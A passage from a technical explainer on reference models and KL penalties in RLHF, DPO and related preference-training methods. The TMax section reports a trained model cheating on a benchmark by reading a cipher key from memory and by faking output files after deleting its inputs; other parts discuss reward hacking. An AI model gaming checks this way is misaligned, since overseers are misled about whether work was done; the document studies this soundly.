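features. Two models with 30 features each, 15 of them shared, would together perform like one model with 40. If all 30 are shared, averaging gains nothing. It also gains nothing if the two tasks have no answers in common.

A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but one experiment fits the idea. The early layers of a network tend to represent basic properties of text, such as the meanings of words, which are useful for both chatting and translating. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, benchmark scores and reward both went up. Splitting the network into three blocks, each with its own ratio α, further improved the trade-off between the two. Six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

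The method also helped Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model that its developers had trained with DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, Zephyr's win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and they don't show how much the method restored of the general abilities Zephyr had lost in alignment training.

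Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this gives the RLHF model only a fifth of the weight. It would be surprising if so small a share kept all the benefit of RLHF, so the experiments may have used α as the weight of the pre-RLHF model instead. A developer copying the recipe should test a range of values.

Averaging can only restore skills the earlier model still had. If supervised fine-tuning has already damaged a skill, developers would have to include the pretrained model in the average, which would also bring back some of that model's tendency to ramble.

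### The tax in newer models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from almost nothing to a severe loss. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) added an adapter to two pretrained models, with a setting λ that controls how strongly it aligns them:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, λ = 0 | Llama-3.1-8B, λ = 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 0 | Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
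| CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart) | 47.6 | 48.0 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The paper describes the overall decline in reasoning as slight. That is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost nearly 17 points on mathematics, about a fifth of its score. A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen a loss of two points. As with InstructGPT, truthfulness improved while other scores fell. The adapter differs from ordinary RLHF, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much ability the same models would lose under PPO.

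*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports another common figure, a 2 to 4 point drop in average benchmark scores when researchers added alignment data during pretraining. MMLU scores hardly changed, while some reasoning scores fell. This figure doesn't measure what RLHF does to a finished model.

Developers also often align a model that has already been aligned. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) distinguishes the alignment tax, which it describes as the loss of pretrained abilities in the first alignment stage, from conflicts between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in later stages. A model can become less helpful in a later stage without forgetting anything from pretraining. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), small amounts of safety data can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests with little loss on standard benchmarks,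 but too much safety training makes it refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The remedy is to adjust the safety data and the reward, since the model may still know the answers it refuses to give.

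## 2023 to 2025: choosing, moving and combining reference models

In PPO, developers can switch off the penalty for moving away from the reference model by setting β to zero. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes the reference in the loss function that trains the model on human comparisons. The choice of reference therefore affects every DPO update, and researchers soon tested other choices, including references that change during training.

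### The reference inside DPO's loss

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Only the difference between two responses' rewards matters for predicting people's choices, and Z drops out of it because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The rest depends only on the policy and the reference, which means that developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

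loss = −log logistic( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

where the logistic function turns log-odds into a probability. PPO's penalty uses the same log-ratios, but in DPO, β times the log-ratio serves as the response's reward.

Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the policy gives them −41 and −49. The log-ratios are now −1 and −11, and at β = 0.1 the predicted preference is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The loss has more than halved even though the preferred response has become less likely. Both responses have lost probability to others that nobody compared. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*,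 point out that both probabilities usually fall during DPO training and link this to over-optimisation.

Unlike PPO, DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss covers only the responses in the dataset. If those responses are long bulleted lists and the reference rarely produces lists, training mostly adjusts the relative probabilities of texts that the policy would rarely produce. Rafailov and colleagues therefore use the SFT model that generated the compared responses as the reference when they have it. For other people's comparisons, where that model may not be available, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data.

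### How closely to follow the reference, and which one

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. Each model served as its own reference, and both trained on 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to about 800 instructions against its own. The scores below are win rates adjusted for answer length. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

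| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

Earlier projects had trained both models with a β of 0.1, which was too high for either. Tulu 2 scored highest with a β of 0.02, but at 0.01 it scored lower than the SFT model.

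The low ranking accuracy at high β follows from the formula. Suppose the reference favours the rejected response by 20 nats, which can easily happen if that response is shorter. If people's preference is worth one point of reward, the best policy at β = 0.1 shifts the gap by 10 nats and still favours the rejected response. At β = 0.01 it shifts the gap by 100 nats, enough to favour the preferred response. However, as β was lowered, ranking accuracy kept rising after the win rate had begun to fall, so it is a poor guide to how low β should be. Liu and colleagues also found that at low β a larger share of tokens had probabilities very different from the reference's, which they suspect makes training unstable.

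In the same study, Liu and colleagues trained the original SFT model using two stronger models as references. A stronger reference could help, but only if it was similar to the model being trained. They think this similarity comes from architecture and pretraining data, and they found that the reference and the trained model didn't need to share a tokenizer.

When the reference differs from the starting model, training no longer starts at zero distance. If the two models' log-probabilities differ by 0.3 nats per token for reasons unrelated to quality, the difference over a 300-token response is 90 nats, or 0.9 points of reward at β = 0.01. Unless the other response in the pair has a similar mismatch, this creates a reward gap equivalent to a preference of about 71% to 29%. This is one possible explanation for why similarity between the two models matters.

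### SimPO: no reference at all

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference from the loss. Their method scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy:

loss = −log logistic( β × [average for y_w − average for y_l] − γ ).

Here β only sets the scale of the scores, and γ is a margin. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred response's average log-probability must be 0.5 nats per token higher than the rejected response's for the predicted preference to reach 50%.

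SimPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of the paper's main comparisons, for example by 21.5% to 15.1% with a Mistral model trained on public data. It also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%, though these savings depend partly on implementation. DPO's dataset is fixed, so developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities separately from training, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO would then need no more memory than SimPO.

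Removing the reference also removed a control on length. Long responses have low probabilities under both the policy and the reference, so much of the effect of length cancels in DPO's log-ratio. SimPO has to divide the response's log-probability by its length instead. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, the Mistral model wrote long, repetitive text and its score fell to 11.9%, well below DPO's.

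The policies still ended fairly close to the SFT model. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models, but they warn that without a reference the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise notes that removing the reference saves memory but leaves the policy freer to drift or collapse.

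Liu and colleagues dispute that reference-free methods are better. When they tuned β, DPO beat ORPO, an earlier reference-free method that had reportedly outperformed DPO. Their objection is weaker against SimPO, because their best DPO score for Mistral, 16.3%, was still about five points below SimPO's score for a Mistral model that another team trained similarly but not identically.

### References that follow the policy

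Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the reference but let it move, in a method called TR-DPO. It has two versions. The soft update changes the reference's weights after every training step:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

The hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the policy every τ steps. The researchers followed Meng and colleagues' set-up for two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, so the AlpacaEval 2 scores allow a rough comparison:

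| Reference during training | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed SFT model (DPO) | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| None (SimPO) | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| Soft update, α = 0.8 | 27.3% | 43.5% |
| Hard update, τ = 32 | 27.7% | 42.8% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues' paper. The two papers report different scores for the Base model before preference training (8.5% and 6.2%), so perhaps two points of the nine-point gain over DPO come from differences in set-up.

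Results with Pythia, an older family of models, were less consistent. When GPT-4 compared 500 Reddit summaries, the 6.9-billion-parameter model with a hard update every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO 49% to 41%, but the version with soft updates lost 40% to 48%. Both versions lost slightly at 12 billion parameters.

An α of 0.8 makes the reference almost a copy of the current policy. The old reference keeps a fifth of its weight at each step, so after five steps the SFT model makes up 0.03% of the mix. The log-ratios then stay near zero, and the loss continues to weight every pair about as heavily as it did at the start of training. Gorbatovski and colleagues consider this an advantage. They argue that with a fixed reference, the loss flattens as training proceeds, and a policy that has begun making the preferred responses less likely can't easily recover.

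*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, used a much slower average as the reference in reinforcement learning. Each step sets the reference's weights to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the policy's. The SFT model still makes up 37% of the reference after 100 steps, but only 0.7% after 500. If the policy's weights change at a steady rate, the reference eventually follows about 99 steps behind. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, but no longer limits how far it gets from the SFT model. Ramé and colleagues describe this as an automatic loosening of the penalty, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model at first and allows higher rewards later.

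WARP trains several policies separately, merges their weights, and moves the result part of the way back toward the iteration's starting model, much as Lin and colleagues did after RLHF. The next iteration starts from there. If each iteration moves the weights one unit in the same direction and the step back keeps 30% of that movement, the starting point after five iterations is 1.5 units from the original one. In tests with Gemma 7B, WARP reached higher rewards at a given KL divergence from the SFT model, but each iteration requires several reinforcement learning runs.

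*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) periodically resets the policy instead of updating a reference model. It trains without a KL penalty and keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, it resets the policy to that average and the average to the initial model. The policy recovers its reward quickly after each reset. In the paper's tests, which included a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B, the method achieved higher reward with less drift than the standard KL penalty in the same number of steps.

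*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, also describes replacing the reference during large-scale training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and every 400 steps the latest policy became the new reference. According to the paper, a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability. ProRL, another 2025 recipe for long runs, also periodically resets its reference to a recent policy.

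R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reward came from checking answers and their format, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. But the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the checks didn't penalize. DeepSeek kept the moving reference for the next model, R1, and added a reward for using the right language. This added reward slightly lowered performance.

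### What the rounds add up to

Suppose a developer trains a policy to the optimum, makes it the new reference and repeats this with the same reward and the same β. The first round gives

π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β),

where π_0 is the SFT model and ∝ means "equal after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1". The second round tilts π_1 by the same factor, and after n rounds

π_n ∝ π_0 exp(n × r/β).

This is exactly the best policy for a single round with coefficient β/n. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* deliberately uses the same rescaling, dividing β by λ to strengthen alignment, so n rounds correspond to λ = n.

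A limit on drift within each round therefore doesn't limit the total drift. If rewards under the SFT model are normally distributed, each round moves the policy the same number of nats from that round's reference, but after n rounds the policy is n² times that number from the SFT model. At half a nat per round, the policy is 50 nats from the SFT model after ten rounds, ten times the 5 nats the developer would get by adding up the distances in the training logs.

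The earlier example with three responses, in which the good answer scores 1, rambling 0 and the exploit 4, shows what can happen. The SFT model is the first reference, and β stays at 0.5:

| Round | Drift from this round's reference (nats) | Drift from the SFT model (nats) | Good answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 94% | 4% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

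If the SFT model stayed the reference, the penalty on the second round's policy would be 4.3 points, more than its average reward of 3.8. With the first round's policy as the reference, the penalty is only 1.4 points. The logged drift is smallest in the third round because the policy has almost nothing left to change.

Some researchers reset the reference because doing so returns the penalty to zero. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains image-description models on increasingly difficult comparisons and replaces the reference after each stage so that a distant reference doesn't hold the policy back. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates accumulate in a similar way. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes each update as a step toward a reward-tilted version of the policy that generated the batch.

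The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum, but real rounds usually stop well short of it. That may explain an apparent conflict with the TR-DPO experiments. According to the formula, a lower β should achieve the same result as moving the reference, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering β in ordinary DPO didn't match TR-DPO. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, GPT-4 gave the policies with moving references higher ratings for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. Their ratings also peaked at a higher value and at a greater distance from the SFT model. The ratings covered only 150 provocative prompts and one small model, but they suggest that a policy's quality can depend on the path it took during training as well as its final distance from the SFT model.

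### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The best defence of a moving reference is that the reward need not stay the same. If developers collect new comparisons after each round and retrain the reward model, the rewards add up instead of one reward repeating:

π_n ∝ π_0 exp( (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / β ).

In the example, the exploit makes up 4% of the first policy's responses, so about one in twelve pairs of responses would include it. Suppose people reject it and the retrained reward model lowers its score from 4 to −2, leaving the other scores unchanged. After the second round, the policy gives the good answer 99.8% of the time and the exploit 0.01%. It is also 0.10 nats from the SFT model, closer than the first policy was.

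The improvement comes mostly from the new labels, which would have solved the problem even if the reference had stayed fixed. A moving reference makes new labels more urgent. For them to work, the exploit has to appear often enough for people to notice it, but not so often that the round has already ruined the policy. Retraining can't remove a fault that people reward every time, so each round would add to it.

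TR-DPO had no such correction, because its comparisons stayed fixed while the reference moved. In other iterative versions of DPO, which Meng and colleagues review, developers have the latest policy generate new responses to compare. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek judged that retraining a reward model would take too many resources, so it relied on exact checks instead. It used learned reward models for R1's general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, which the moving reference no longer prevented.

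### Several references at once

A developer may want a policy to stay near two models, such as one that chats well and another that is good at mathematics. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when the penalty is a weighted sum of KL divergences:

average reward − β × [ α_1 KL(π ‖ π_1) + … + α_K KL(π ‖ π_K) ],

with weights α that add up to 1. Each divergence contains the same term for the policy's own entropy, so only the references' log-probabilities need combining. Their weighted average is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean. The best policy is therefore the usual reward-tilted one, with a single combined reference:

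π_combined ∝ π_1^α_1 × … × π_K^α_K.

An earlier method had used an approximation that amounts to a weighted harmonic mean. With two invented references and equal weights, the difference is substantial:

| Response | Chat model | Mathematics model | Exact combination | Earlier approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and friendly | 60% | 30% | 74% | 91% |
| Friendly but wrong | 39% | 1% | 11% | 4% |
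| Correct but curt | 1% | 69% | 15% | 4% |

Both combinations favour the response that has a reasonable probability under both models. If either model gives a response zero probability, so does the combination. The paper argues that several references would bring more diversity than one, but in this example the combined reference is more concentrated than either model. Several references are better suited to keeping responses that are likely under all the models than to covering every response that any one of them can produce.

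The responses that both reference models make likely may also be poor. Giving equal weight to the SFT model from the earlier example and its pretrained model, perhaps to protect general abilities, produces a reference that rambles 59% of the time. A single reference that already has both skills would be simpler.

Each additional reference has to process every response during training, which takes memory and time. The per-token form of the penalty also requires references that divide text into the same tokens. Averaging the weights of two SFT models into one reference, as in earlier work, takes less memory and time but has no comparable theory to support it. Using several references is hardest to justify when they are nearly identical, because the combination then differs little from any one of them.

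One case where a second reference could be worth the cost is a long run with a moving reference. Suppose the recent policy gets a weight of α and the original SFT model gets the rest. Each round then keeps only a fraction α of the accumulated tilt before adding another r/β, so with an unchanged reward the total can never exceed

r / (β × (1 − α)).

With equal weights, the effect of all the rounds together is at most that of halving β once. Even that would be too much in the three-response example, where halving β made the exploit 95% of the output. Giving the SFT model nine-tenths of the weight would limit the effect to that of lowering β by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45.

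## From 2025: reinforcement learning without a reference model

In 2025 many developers stopped penalizing distance from a reference model, at first mainly when training models to reason. These runs use a verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running tests on a program. Such a reward removes much of the reason to stay close to the reference.

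### What a check changes

A reward model learns from particular text and becomes less reliable on text unlike it. But a program that checks for the answer 56 gives the same reward whether the working is in clear English or an unreadable mix of languages, so distance from the reference model doesn't by itself make the reward misleading. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, agrees that this is broadly why such recipes omit the KL term. He adds that in his team's Tülu 3 project, models learned mathematics from checked answers without getting worse at other tasks.

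The reward from a check also has a maximum. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of being correct by exp(1/β). As β approaches zero, that policy becomes the reference with its wrong answers removed. For a problem that the reference solves 10% of the time, this takes only 2.3 nats of drift (the natural logarithm of 10). Drifting further can't raise the reward, whereas with a learned reward model it usually can.

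Models can still game checks whose tests are weak. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks on the command line, using about 14,600 tasks that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written along with their tests. For a later version of the paper, they had GPT-5.6 Sol review the tasks. It judged that 76% had tests too weak to show that the task had been done and that another 11% gave away the answer or the tests. It found no problem in only 8%. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to repair most of the faulty tasks.

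They also found two clear cases of cheating in a trained model's work on a benchmark. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but read the key from the program's memory. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and entered the results manually. The benchmark's tests gave both attempts a score of zero.

A KL penalty would do little to prevent such tricks at the coefficients used for reasoning models. Making a one-in-a-million trick certain takes 13.8 nats, which at DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001 adds a penalty of 0.014 points, against a reward of 1 for passing. The penalty would exceed the reward only if β were above 0.072, and it would then be just as large for an honest solution that the starting model found equally rarely, whereas better tests can distinguish the two.

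### GRPO's KL term

Many of these recipes use GRPO. PPO puts the KL penalty in the reward, but GRPO puts it in the loss (the quantity that training reduces), so the software calculates how the KL formula itself changes as each weight changes.

In principle both penalize the same drift. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, show that in practice they can push the policy quite differently, depending on which estimate of the KL divergence the loss contains. Write δ for the reference's probability of a sampled response divided by the policy's. The three common estimates are

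k1 = −log δ;

k2 = ½ (log δ)²;

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ.

The average of k1, the log-ratio, is exactly the KL divergence. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1, and this term averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so k3 has the same average as k1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it is usually less noisy when the two models are close. The average of k2 only approximates the KL divergence.

The same formulas work for single tokens. In the earlier example of a policy that answered "Great question! Paris.", they give:

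| Token | Policy's probability | Reference's probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.60 | 0.06 | 2.30 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

GRPO uses k3 to estimate the KL divergence. According to Liu and colleagues, GRPO's developers justified this choice by saying that k3 is a good estimator. But k3 can have infinite variance when the two models differ greatly on rare text. Even a good estimate of the KL divergence can also work poorly as a training objective for reducing it.

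### Why a good estimate can give a poor gradient

Changing the policy's weights affects its KL divergence by changing each response's log-ratio and how often the policy produces that response. When an estimate of the divergence serves as a loss, the software holds the sampled responses fixed, so the gradient includes only the effect through the log-ratios.

With k1, the loss contains an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence but adds only noise to training. The reference's log-probability is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights). Only the gradient of the policy's own log-probability remains, and this averages to zero over the policy's responses because their probabilities add up to 1.

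The correct gradient multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by its log-ratio. PPO does this when it puts k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same effect, since the derivative of half a square is the thing that was squared. With k3, the multiplier is 1 − δ. In this table, a positive multiplier makes a response less likely and a negative one makes it more likely:

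| Policy's probability, relative to the reference's | Correct multiplier | k1 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.6 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Equal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One tenth | −2.3 | 1 | −9 |
| One hundredth | −4.6 | 1 | −99 |

k3 is nearly right when the policy is close to the reference. Farther away, it restrains a response that has become 100 times as likely barely more than one that has become 10 times as likely, and it applies a very large correction when the policy samples a response it has almost stopped producing.

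Averaging k3's gradient over the policy's responses shows what it actually reduces:

average of (1 − π_ref/π) × gradient of log π = −Σ π_ref × gradient of log π.

The right-hand side is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), the divergence in reverse order. OpenAI's pretraining mix for InstructGPT also worked in this direction. GRPO's term therefore mainly keeps the policy able to produce responses that the reference would write, and does less to prevent new text that the reference would almost never write. This gradient result holds when the responses come from the current policy, but many implementations reuse a batch for several updates without the necessary reweighting. Liu and colleagues identify this as a further source of bias.

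They tested the estimates by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on about 7,300 problems. With k1 in the loss, training was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Both k2 and k3 limited how far the policy moved from the reference and lowered its reward, but k2 kept it closer to the reference than k3 did and gave steadier rewards. ProRL, the 2025 recipe that periodically resets its reference, also uses k2.

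The coefficient β in this test was 0.5, which is very high for a reward based on checking answers. At that value, even the best policy raises a 10% chance of solving a problem to only 45%. At 0.05, it would solve the problem almost every time. The lower rewards in the experiment therefore don't show that a small penalty must reduce accuracy.

### Recipes with no penalty

Lambert writes that DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, removed the KL term so that models could explore during long chains of reasoning. He lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and Mistral's Magistral as other 2025 recipes that trained with β at zero.

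The penalty is hard to set for long responses. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and each adds 0.02 nats of drift, mostly through changes of wording that don't affect the answer. The total drift is 200 nats. If the software sums the drift over tokens, then at β = 0.05 the penalty is 10 points, ten times the reward for a correct answer. If it averages the drift instead, the penalty is 0.001 points and has little effect.

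Developers of newer models have given shorter explanations. The technical report on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2026, says "we remove the KL regularization term to accelerate RL improvement". This claim is about speed and doesn't address whether a slower run with the penalty would have ended up better or worse. Lambert says that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. For K3, part of the evidence is only that, as he notes, its report never mentions KL in the training objective.

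Removing the reference also saves memory and computation. At two bytes per weight, a frozen copy of a 9-billion-parameter model takes 18 gigabytes, and a copy of Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters, would take about 2 terabytes. By a common rule of thumb, running a model over a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on that token takes about six. Running a reference the same size as the policy therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the combined computation of running the reference and training the policy.

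The saving over a whole run is smaller, because generating the responses often uses most of the hardware. Ivison and colleagues typically used two groups of machines for training and six for generation, so cutting a quarter of the work on the training machines would save about a sixteenth of the total.

Some teams keep a reference model only to measure how far the trained model drifts from it. Lambert shows a run in which the pretrained OLMo-2-7B model was trained on verifiable rewards with β set to zero. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy. A developer could avoid most of the extra computation by measuring the divergence only occasionally.

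### A small penalty in TMax

Ivison and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on long command-line tasks, where training was often unstable. Their main model started from Qwen 3.5 9B, which its developers had already trained extensively. Adding their own supervised stage lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of command-line work, from 41.9 to 35.5, so they went straight to reinforcement learning. They therefore had no classic reference model, meaning one they had fine-tuned on demonstrations themselves.

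For each task, the policy made 32 attempts, each with up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, with the reward falling sharply and the policy getting worse at its tasks. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward. The final recipe set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

The researchers report this in a single sentence, without giving the coefficient, the size of either effect or the number of runs. A smaller β might have kept some of the stability with less loss of reward, and a longer run might have closed the gap in reward. In theory, a small penalty should hardly lower the best achievable reward. Even if the starting model solves a task only once in a thousand attempts, solving it every time requires a divergence of 6.9 nats, which is a penalty of 0.35 points at β = 0.05. The lower reward therefore probably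 comes from slower learning, or from drift unrelated to solving the tasks.

The team's method of choosing its final model also made the penalty less useful. They tested the policy every 100 steps and kept the best version, so a collapse at step 400 would not affect a good model saved at step 300. Under this rule, a penalty that makes the collapse less severe but lowers peak performance leads to a worse final model. Such a penalty might be more useful in a run that has to continue for thousands of steps.

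Without the penalty, the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 41.9 to 57.2 on Terminal-Bench Lite, from 44.0 to 53.5 on a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 73.3 to 91.1 on competition mathematics when it could use the command line. The training rewarded similar abilities, so these gains are weak evidence about more distant skills such as translation.

### What makes long runs collapse

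Ivison and colleagues trace part of the instability to a mismatch between the program that generates responses quickly and the one that computes the updates. The two programs do arithmetic slightly differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities in each. In this recipe, the generating program may also use weights up to four steps old. The update then relies on probabilities that differ from those that produced the text.

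Long tasks seem to make this worse. In TMax, instability increased after about ten turns of the model acting and reading the result, and did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five turns. The team reduced the mismatch by computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. Training was also steadier with 32 attempts per task than with 8.

None of these problems depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Lambert argues that drift from the sampler, the version of the policy that generated the text, has become the main cause of failure for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). A penalty based on a reference from hundreds of steps ago addresses this drift only indirectly.

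### Limits on drift from the sampler

PPO's clipping was supposed to keep each update close to the sampler, but it does so by comparing ratios of probabilities. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratios are a bad measure for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any point. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), looks at how much probability has moved. Its simplest version uses the absolute difference

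| sampler's probability of the token − policy's probability of the token |.

If the difference exceeds a threshold, DPPO ignores any update that would push the token's probability further in the same direction. It still allows updates that bring the policy back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the change as a limit on absolute shifts in place of relative ones. Two cases from Qi and colleagues show the effect, here with PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a DPPO threshold of 0.1, as in TMax:

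| Token | Sampler | Policy now | Ratio | Difference | PPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Blocks a further rise | Allows it |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows a further fall | Blocks it |

The common token has lost 19 percentage points of probability to other tokens, which could change the text a great deal, while the rare token has gained about one. PPO's clipping limits only the rare token's change. Rare tokens may matter for learning, because a new line of reasoning often begins with a word the model seldom used before. When Qi and colleagues removed clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a small Qwen model learned noticeably faster.

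In a test of stability, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually reach 100% on these. Methods with no limit on drift from the sampler collapsed despite very small updates, while DPPO came close to 100%.

The limit has to use the probabilities the sampler recorded when it generated each response. Many systems recompute them with the training program, which hides the mismatch between the two programs. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. Using the recorded probabilities also avoids an extra run of the model over each response, which they estimate reduces training computation by about 25%.

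At most 0.5% of updates caused the damage. These updates penalized a token in a bad response after its probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more, and blocking them was enough to prevent the collapse. When only updates after a fall of 0.8 or more were blocked, training still collapsed. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing a token to which the model assigns a high probability can corrupt the model's knowledge.

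According to Lambert, the GLM-5 and Kimi teams also discard the updates for tokens whose probabilities have moved too far from the sampler's. In TMax, switching from GRPO to DPPO seemed to limit the collapses, though it did not end them.

Like PPO's clipping, these limits stabilize updates but don't hold the policy near its starting model, because the baseline moves with the policy. Suppose a token starts at a probability of 0.01 and gains 0.1 with each new batch. After nine batches its probability is 0.91, which puts its log-probability 4.5 nats above the starting model's, and DPPO has not blocked any of the updates. Under PPO's clipping, the same token could reach only 0.05 in nine batches. DPPO may therefore let a policy leave its starting point faster, at least where the policy makes rare tokens more likely.

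### When people's preferences supply the reward

Programs can't check the answers to most questions people ask a chat assistant, so developers still use reward models to train for tone, helpfulness and style. The argument for dropping the reference model doesn't apply to this training. Limiting each update prevents sudden collapse, but the policy can still move toward flattering or padded answers in small, stable steps while its reward score rises.

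Qi and colleagues also tried DPPO with a learned reward model, on Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For both models, the reward rose faster and ended higher than with GRPO. A higher learned reward could mean better answers or more over-optimisation. The Qwen models also did very well on AlpacaEval 2, where DPPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of about 81%, so the gain wasn't confined to the reward model's own score. But another language model judges that test, and it may share some of the reward model's biases. The experiment compares two ways of limiting updates, so it can't show whether a reference would have helped.

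Developers who drop the reference here need another protection. They can collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, or stop early, as DeepSeek did with R1's learned rewards. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty improved quality no more than early stopping did. The penalty's practical advantage is that drift levels off without anyone having to choose when to stop, which is hard when the true quality of the answers is unknown.

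Open-instruct, the training software that TMax extends, still has a KL term in 2026, with a fixed β of 0.05 applied in the loss, according to Lambert. TMax set β to zero instead. Developers who train on both kinds of reward could similarly set β for each prompt, penalizing drift only where a reward model gives the score.

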